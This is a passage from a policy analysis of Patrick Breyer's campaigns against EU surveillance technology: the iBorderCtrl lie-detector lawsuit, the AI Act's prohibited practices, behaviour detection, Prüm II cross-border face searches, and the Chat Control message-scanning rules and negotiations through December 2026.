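The court also criticised Breyer for using technical means to remove the redactions from a communication plan and putting the full text on his website while the case was pending. It made him pay both sides' costs for that episode. The agency had to pay half of his remaining costs, as well as its own.

Breyer appealed in February 2022. He now accepted that the protected passages were commercially sensitive and argued only that the public interest should prevail. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (C-135/22 P). De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains that the judges found two errors in the first ruling. The right of governments and EU institutions to see research results does not satisfy the public's interest, because they must keep what they see confidential. The researchers' duty to respect fundamental rights does not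 prove that they did so, and therefore cannot justify refusing access to people who want to check. Neither error changed the outcome, because the first court had other grounds for its decision.

The campaign group ARTICLE 19 objected in *EU* that there is no reason to delay public debate until a technology is ready for use. This is a strong objection, because a debate about whether the EU should fund something comes too late once the EU has paid for it. Relying on published results is also less reassuring when, as Breyer points out, the only scientific assessments came from the university whose researchers had patented the technology and were selling it.

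The grant agreement protected confidential papers for four years after the project's planned 36 months, and this period ended about a week before the appeal ruling. The agency could still refuse a new request on commercial grounds, but it could no longer cite the agreement's confidentiality period.

### What the papers show

Breyer undid the redactions in the communication plan, so the public saw it in full. His *Big brother „video lie detector“* (2021) quotes it at length. The plan acknowledged that using the lie detector at borders would need "a statutory legal basis". To encourage such reforms, the partners intended to present their work to members of parliament, the Commission and border authorities. They doubted they could win over a robust majority of citizens and worried that a controversial public debate might get in the way.

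Breyer said that the project had used research money to lobby for new laws. The plan shows that the partners intended to do this, and *EU project iBorderCtrl* reports that the lead company presented the results to Frontex, the EU's border agency. But Frontex doesn't make laws, and the plan doesn't prove that anyone approached legislators. The plan is more damaging to the Commission's statement that the project did not envisage deploying a working system, since the partners were clearly thinking about deployment.

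On the day he lost the appeal, Breyer published the papers that the agency had released after the first judgment. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, he wrote that they prove everyone involved knew the lie detector would be "illegal and unethical". It is plausible that they knew it would be illegal, since the partners wrote that they needed a new law. His claim that they knew it would be unethical goes further than the plan, which attributes the ethical objections to "others", meaning members of the public.

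The lie detector never went into regular use. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) found no lie detectors or emotion detectors in operation at EU borders. Breyer told Bacchi in 2021 that the technology was unlikely to return there. He was more worried that companies would use it to screen job applicants or insurance claims. The EU gave about €8 million to a follow-up project, TRESSPASS, which studied risk profiles of travellers, real-time analysis of their behaviour at airports, and tools to help guards judge a traveller's sincerity.

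### What the AI Act bans

In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition at borders and in policing, which would have ruled out a system like iBorderCtrl. The governments didn't accept the ban. The table compares Parliament's position with the final Article 5.

| Practice | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
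| Predictive policing | Ban on predicting offences from profiles, personality traits, location or past crimes | Ban only where a person's risk score rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Biometric categorisation | Ban on sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics | Ban on inferring race, beliefs, sexual orientation and a few other traits, with an exception for police data |
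| Face scraping | Ban on building face databases by untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV | The same |

Breyer complained that lie detectors and "racial classification" remain available to governments. He is right about lie detectors, because the European Union's *Article 5* (2024) forbids inferring emotions only "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", which does not protect travellers at a border post. The Act treats lie detectors used by police and border authorities as high-risk systems, subject to duties such as testing and human oversight, but these duties will not apply before December 2027. As with facial recognition, a government would still need another legal basis to use them, as the iBorderCtrl partners knew.

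The ban may cover the job interviews that worried Breyer, although a developer could argue that detecting lies is different from detecting emotions. It does not cover insurance claims.

His complaint about racial classification is mostly wrong. The Act prohibits everyone, governments included, from using biometric data to infer an individual's race, as Modulos' *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025) notes. But the ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". This exception could be harmless, for example if the police use it to check that a set of test pictures includes enough dark-skinned faces, but it could also let them sort a picture database by skin colour when looking for a suspect. The wording is vague enough to justify some of Breyer's suspicion, though it would be odd to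 read it as permission for what the same paragraph forbids.

The AI Act's ban on predictive policing stops the police from using software that predicts whether somebody will commit a crime based "solely" on a profile, such as their nationality, address and debts. According to the text reproduced by Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, the police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". This exception seems reasonable for investigating a crime that has happened, but a police force can also add one such fact to a profile and argue that the score no longer rests on profiling alone. Software that predicts where crimes will happen, rather than who will commit them, generally falls outside the ban.

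The ban on face scraping is the campaigners' clearest success, because its text survived the negotiations intact. Search engines such as PimEyes, which journalists used to find Daniela Klette, depend on collecting faces from the open internet. Police who want to search the whole internet for a face therefore have to explain where their database comes from.

### Behaviour detection

Behaviour detection software flags movements or conduct it classifies as unusual, without necessarily identifying anyone. In June 2023, MEPs from the liberals, Socialists, Greens and The Left proposed banning it in public spaces. According to Patrick Breyer, the amendment failed by 277 votes to 306, with 38 abstentions.

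Patrick Breyer's main objection to behaviour detection is that people who know a computer is looking for unusual behaviour will stop behaving unusually. A week before the vote, he warned that France and Hamburg were about to introduce "suspicion machines" that teach people to conform. He also said that studies and experience prove them useless for catching criminals, but named no study.

How far the objection holds depends on what the software looks for. Software that reports any unusual behaviour gives people a reason to conform. For the 2024 Paris Olympics, France forbade facial recognition but allowed software to look for eight kinds of event, including fires, abandoned objects, falls and dangerous crowding, which have little to do with eccentricity. Hamburg's police tested software in 2023 that reported people hitting, kicking or lying on the ground. Somebody lying on the ground may need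 an ambulance, but may also be homeless and asleep, so even a narrow list can direct police attention to people who have done nothing wrong.

The authorities argue that no officer can watch hundreds of screens at once, and that software that picks out events is less intrusive than software that picks out people. This is a fair point that Breyer's comparison with China does not address. However, the official committee that evaluated the French trial, chaired by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, found that the software performed very unevenly. It did fairly well at spotting people who entered closed areas or moved against the flow, but badly at spotting abandoned objects and fires. These findings support what Breyer says about false alarms for some uses, but not his claim that the technology is useless.

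### Searching for a face across borders

Prüm II, Regulation (EU) 2024/982, lets one country's police search for a face in another country's police databases. The older Prüm system, in place since 2008, already allowed such searches for DNA, fingerprints and vehicle registrations. Parliament approved the new version in February 2024 by a large majority.

Suppose police in Vienna have a picture of an unknown burglar. They send it to a central router, a computer system that passes the search on to the other countries and to Europol, the EU's police agency. Each national system compares the face with its own collection and returns a list of likely candidates. The router does not store the pictures in a central European database. Officials in Vienna must then check whether any of the candidates matches. The other country sends the person's name and other basic details only after they confirm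 a match, normally within 48 hours of the confirmation.

The searches cover police crime databases, which mainly hold pictures of suspects and convicted offenders, but not passport or driving licence registers. National law decides whose pictures the police may keep, and for how long. Someone who was photographed by one country's police years ago but never convicted may therefore turn up in another country's search if the first country has kept the picture.

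Breyer's objections to searching recorded footage also apply here. The regulation allows face searches for any offence with a maximum sentence of at least one year, while the AI Act sets that threshold at four years for a live search for a suspect. In Germany, simple trespass carries up to one year and property damage up to two, so the petty offences he warned about would qualify. A list of lookalikes also consists mostly of innocent people. If it shows ten different people, at least nine are the wrong person, and avoiding a false match depends on how carefully the officer compares the pictures.

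The regulation's supporters reply that criminals cross Europe's open borders easily, while police lose time asking one country after another. They can also point out that the regulation permits searches only in individual cases and adds no new cameras. Breyer's term "biometric mass surveillance" therefore fits it poorly. But when a street camera supplies a picture of an unknown person, Prüm II lets police compare it with many more faces.

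The regulation entered into force in April 2024, but the face searches cannot start until the EU's IT agency, eu-LISA, has built and tested the router and the Commission has then set a date for using it.

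## The scanning of private messages

Breyer has kept campaigning since he left the European Parliament, most visibly against software that searches private messages for child sexual abuse material. He sees this as the same problem as face recognition in the street, because the software searches everyone to find a few. He called such scanning as unacceptable as "indiscriminately opening everyone's physical mail" in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*.

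Message scanning looks for illegal content, whereas facial recognition looks for people on a watchlist. Scanning can therefore lead the police to an offender whom nobody suspected, which strengthens the case for it. But it also intrudes more deeply, because people's messages reveal far more about them than their faces do.

Companies, not the police, scan the messages, which raises a legal problem. In *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, the media law scholar Dreyer (2026) points out that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted mass surveillance by the state only under strict conditions. The rules therefore let private firms do something that the authorities probably could not.

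### How the software scans a message

The simplest technique can find only images that investigators have already confirmed as illegal. A database holds a fingerprint of each one, a string of numbers computed from the picture that stays nearly the same if somebody resizes or compresses the file. The provider computes the fingerprint of every picture its users send and compares it with the database. Mistakes happen when two different pictures have similar fingerprints, which is rare, or when someone has added a picture to the database that doesn't belong there.

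To find new images, providers use AI classifiers, which they train on labelled pictures to score how likely an unfamiliar picture is to show abuse. As with face recognition, the provider chooses the score that triggers an alert. Whether a picture shows abuse depends on age and context, and the classifier can get these wrong for a parent's beach photo, a young-looking adult or a picture that a teenager took of herself. No database can confirm the result, so a person has to look at the picture. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless picture in 10,000 would raise 100,000 false alerts for every billion pictures.

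Other AI software scans text for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. It looks for patterns such as questions about age and requests for pictures or secrecy. The same words can be innocent or sinister depending on who writes them, and the software often lacks that information. It could mistake two teenagers flirting, or a survivor describing past abuse to a friend, for an offence in progress. Breyer's comparison with opening the post fits this technique best, because the software has to scan everybody's conversations.

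Scanning on a provider's servers doesn't work if the messages are end-to-end encrypted, because only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt them. Client-side scanning instead checks the message on the phone, before encryption or after decryption. The encryption stays intact, but the user's phone may report the message to somebody else. In a 2021 paper, security researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Users would also have trouble checking what is on the list of fingerprints, and a government could add political images to it.

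### How Chat Control 1.0 lapsed and came back

On 21 December 2020 the EU's rules on confidential communications began to apply to chat and webmail services, so companies that scanned messages no longer had a legal basis for doing so. The EU responded with a temporary exception, which critics call Chat Control 1.0. It allows providers to scan messages but does not require them to. Parliament passed it on 6 July 2021 by 537 votes to 133, with 24 abstentions, and Breyer voted against it. In 2024 the EU extended it until 3 April 2026.

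Parliament was less willing to extend the rules the next time. On 11 March 2026 it offered a shorter, narrower extension, until August 2027, but its talks with the governments failed. Later that month it rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Members had earlier rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, according to a post by Breyer quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), a blog entry with later updates. The rules lapsed after 3 April.

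By late June, the governments were considering reviving the message-scanning rules, a move Euronews called risky in its headline, *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). Breyer relaunched his campaign website and attacked "undemocratic" backroom deals. The Council then adopted a position in favour of restoring the rules, which sent the matter to a second reading in Parliament, where different voting rules apply.

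At first reading, a simple majority of the members voting is enough to reject a proposal. At second reading, the Council's text stands unless an absolute majority of all members, 361 out of 720, votes to reject or amend it, so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote for the text.

On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, 47 short of the majority they needed, while 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained. An amendment to allow scanning only of suspects identified by the judiciary also fell short of that majority, although members backed it by 322 votes to 255. Parliament did exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. Later in July the Council adopted the amended rules as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. The rules are valid until 3 April 2028, or until the EU agrees on a permanent law.

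Breyer says this is not democracy, because the law came into force without Parliament's approval. He also complains that Parliament's conservative leadership scheduled the vote for the last day before the summer break, when many members were likely to be away. The rule is an ordinary one in the EU treaties, and every member knew about it. More than 100 members did not vote, and 47 more votes for rejection would have blocked the law.

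The institutions' use of the rule is harder to defend. Dreyer considers the procedure formally legal but not customary, because the Council brought back, unchanged and under an urgent procedure, a proposal that Parliament had just rejected. He adds that the rush could mean skipping committee work, hearings and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. Breyer's criticism of the process is fair, but the law is still valid, and the elected governments of nearly all member states voted for it.

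### What Breyer's figures measure

Breyer cites German police and European Commission figures to argue that scanning has failed. His best-known figure comes from the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). In July, he wrote in *EU governments adopt return of Chat Control 1.0* that 52% of all incoming alerts "are not criminally relevant in the first place". Two weeks earlier, he had put the share at 48%.

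The two figures probably belong to different years. The lower one matches the BKA's count for 2024, when 99,375 of 205,728 reports from the United States were irrelevant under German criminal law. The higher one seems to refer to 2025, because Breyer also mentions a record 113,000 irrelevant items "last year", which would be 52% of about 217,000.

American companies send their reports to a clearing house in the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them on to the police in the user's country. A report can be legally irrelevant even if the software worked correctly. The software may have matched a picture that German law doesn't prohibit, or the report may contain too little information to prove an offence. Some of the irrelevant reports are surely software errors, but the percentage doesn't show how many. Breyer's phrase "false alarms"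 blurs this distinction, though it makes little difference to an innocent person whose private pictures end up with the police.

The BKA figure also covers much more than private messages. Breyer himself, citing the Commission's data, says that only 36% of abuse reports in 2024 came from private chats. Most came from public posts and cloud storage, which companies could scan without the temporary rules. The error rate for chats could therefore be higher or lower than 52%.

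Breyer presents the 36% of reports that came from private messages as a small share, but it is more than a third. If the share was the same in Germany, about 74,000 of the reports in 2024 came from private messages, and if half of those were relevant, they gave the police well over 30,000 usable leads. That is a rough guess, but it makes chat scanning hard to dismiss as marginal.

His most serious point is that the Commission admits it has no evidence that scanning private messages has led to more convictions or more rescued children. This does not prove that scanning fails, because measuring its effect would require following individual reports through the police and courts of 27 countries. But the rules were in force for almost five years before they lapsed, and governments that want to make them permanent should be able to say what they achieved. A representative of the German group Digitale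 Gesellschaft also said that the Commission's own assessment does not clearly show whether mass scanning is proportionate.

Some of Breyer's other claims need correcting. He says the system "criminalises" children en masse, because 40% of German investigations into child abuse images in 2025 concerned children themselves, more than 8,000 of them. Those figures include investigations unrelated to message scanning, and Germany cannot prosecute anyone under 14, though a police inquiry can still frighten a twelve-year-old who forwarded a picture without thinking. Breyer also writes that European messaging and email providers have never scanned messages. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), the Commission names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that do. Yubo is French, though it is a social network rather than a pure messaging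 service.

### The case for scanning

Supporters of scanning are concerned first with the children in the images, who are exposed again each time a copy circulates. Fingerprint matching finds copies quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, describes matching known images as effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. Dreyer, who has doubts about the law, agrees that mass scanning can identify many images and seems effective for removing them and pursuing offenders.

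They also argue that police can't order a search of a suspect they have never heard of. This is the best objection to Breyer's preferred alternative, which is to search only suspects' messages. He would use undercover investigations in abuse networks to find offenders, and he would have the authorities systematically remove material from the public internet. Undercover work may well reach the most dangerous groups, but it is less likely to reach someone who abuses a child at home and sends pictures to one acquaintance.

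Breyer replies that this hardly matters in practice, because an estimated 99% of Meta's reports concern already known material, which rarely helps to stop ongoing abuse. That is a reasonable argument against using the number of reports to measure how many children are saved. But a person who collects old pictures may also be abusing a child now, and the police would have no reason to investigate him without the report.

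Supporters warned of a "protection gap" when the rules lapsed. Their best evidence comes from an earlier gap, which began in December 2020. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports about EU users over 18 weeks. In 2026 the effect was probably smaller, because most providers went on scanning without a clear legal basis, according to Dreyer. Breyer calls the gap a myth, pointing out that user reports, court-ordered wiretaps and the scanning of public posts all remained available. The 2020 figures suggest that a real halt to scanning would deprive the police of many reports, but they don't show how many of those reports would have mattered.

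*Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation warned on 2 December 2026 that "children's safety online is at risk" unless the EU agrees on permanent rules without delay. The Irish Children's Rights Alliance also wants lasting protections, but wants them to respect privacy. In the negotiations, the Commission argues that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from searching on a large scale. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok. But if outside groups could find the videos, they were presumably public, and TikTok didn't need access to private messages to remove them.

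Patrick Breyer accuses groups that favour scanning of serving commercial interests. In a reply to them, he notes that Thorn, an American organisation that sells scanning technology, spends hundreds of thousands of euros on lobbying in Brussels. This is a good reason to check Thorn's claims about accuracy, but it doesn't show that they are false.

He also says that encryption is making these scans obsolete and has caused a 50% fall in American reports since 2022. Supporters can use the same fall to argue for scanning messages on users' phones.

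Survivors of abuse disagree about scanning. Alexander Hanff, who was abused as a child, says he relied on confidential communications to find justice for 28 schoolboys, himself included, and that survivors lose their voice without privacy. Another survivor is suing Meta over its scanning. But the Brave Movement, a survivor-led campaign, has lobbied for the permanent EU law. Hanff's argument is strongest against grooming detection, because a survivor's account of abuse is the kind of text that such software could misclassify. It is weaker against fingerprint matching, which doesn't analyse what survivors write.

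### Chat Control 2.0

The Commission proposed the permanent law, the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, on 11 May 2022. Critics call it Chat Control 2.0. The original draft would have let authorities order a service to search its users' messages for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming. The orders could also cover encrypted services, whose providers would have needed client-side scanning to comply.

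Breyer negotiated Parliament's response as shadow rapporteur for Greens/EFA, and he says in *Former MEP Patrick Breyer* that he co-negotiated it. The lead negotiator was Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish conservative, so the result was a cross-party compromise rather than Breyer's own text. The civil liberties committee backed it in November 2023 by 51 votes to 2, with one abstention.

Parliament's version would first require providers to design safer services. A judicial authority could then order a search as a last resort and for a limited time, if there were reasonable grounds to suspect particular users or a particular group. End-to-end encrypted messages would be exempt from scanning. Breyer got much more of what he wanted in this version than in the AI Act.

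The governments took until 26 November 2025 to agree on their own position. They dropped mandatory scanning and proposed making voluntary scanning permanent. Patrick Breyer claimed a partial victory but told TechRadar, in *A disaster waiting to happen*, that the governments were legitimising "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance". Security researchers also welcomed the end of mandatory detection on devices but objected to voluntary scanning, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*.

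| Position | Whose messages | Who decides | Is scanning mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2022 | Those of all users of a service under an order | A court or independent authority | Yes, under an order |
| Parliament, 2023 | Those of suspects, individually or as a group | A judicial authority | Yes, under an order |
| Council, 2025 | Those of all users of a service that chooses to scan | The provider | No |

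Parliament would force companies to search a few people's messages, while the governments would let companies search everyone's. The two sides again failed to agree on private chats at the sixth trilogue, on 29 September 2026, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026).

According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments wanted providers to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, while Parliament would accept only targeted searches for known material. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports from the cable that Ireland, which chairs the governments' talks until the end of the year, was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of the political groups. Ireland denied having contacted them. Markéta Gregorová, the last Pirate in the European Parliament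 and now a negotiator for the Greens, argues that any law permitting mass surveillance would fail in court.

On 1 December, the day before national ambassadors were due to discuss a new mandate, Breyer (2026) warned that governments planned to approve indiscriminate scanning, "mandatory in future, even on encrypted messengers". His warning went further than what was known of the talks. In June the three institutions had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, and the Council's position made scanning voluntary.

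But his warning had some basis. According to a paper leaked the same day, the Irish presidency had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this could open the way to client-side scanning, Reuter reports. Negotiators were also discussing wider, mandatory detection orders alongside voluntary scanning. Breyer combined these separate proposals into one, but the proposal on encrypted messages concerned voluntary scanning, and nothing in the leaked proposals, as reported, would force encrypted messengers to scan everyone.

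Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had urged the EU, before the ambassadors met on 2 December, to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The outcome of the meeting was still unclear on 5 December, and the next trilogue was due on 8 December. If the negotiators fail again, the temporary rules continue until April 2028. Breyer complained in July that this gives the governments no reason to compromise, since they can keep the scanning they want without a deal.
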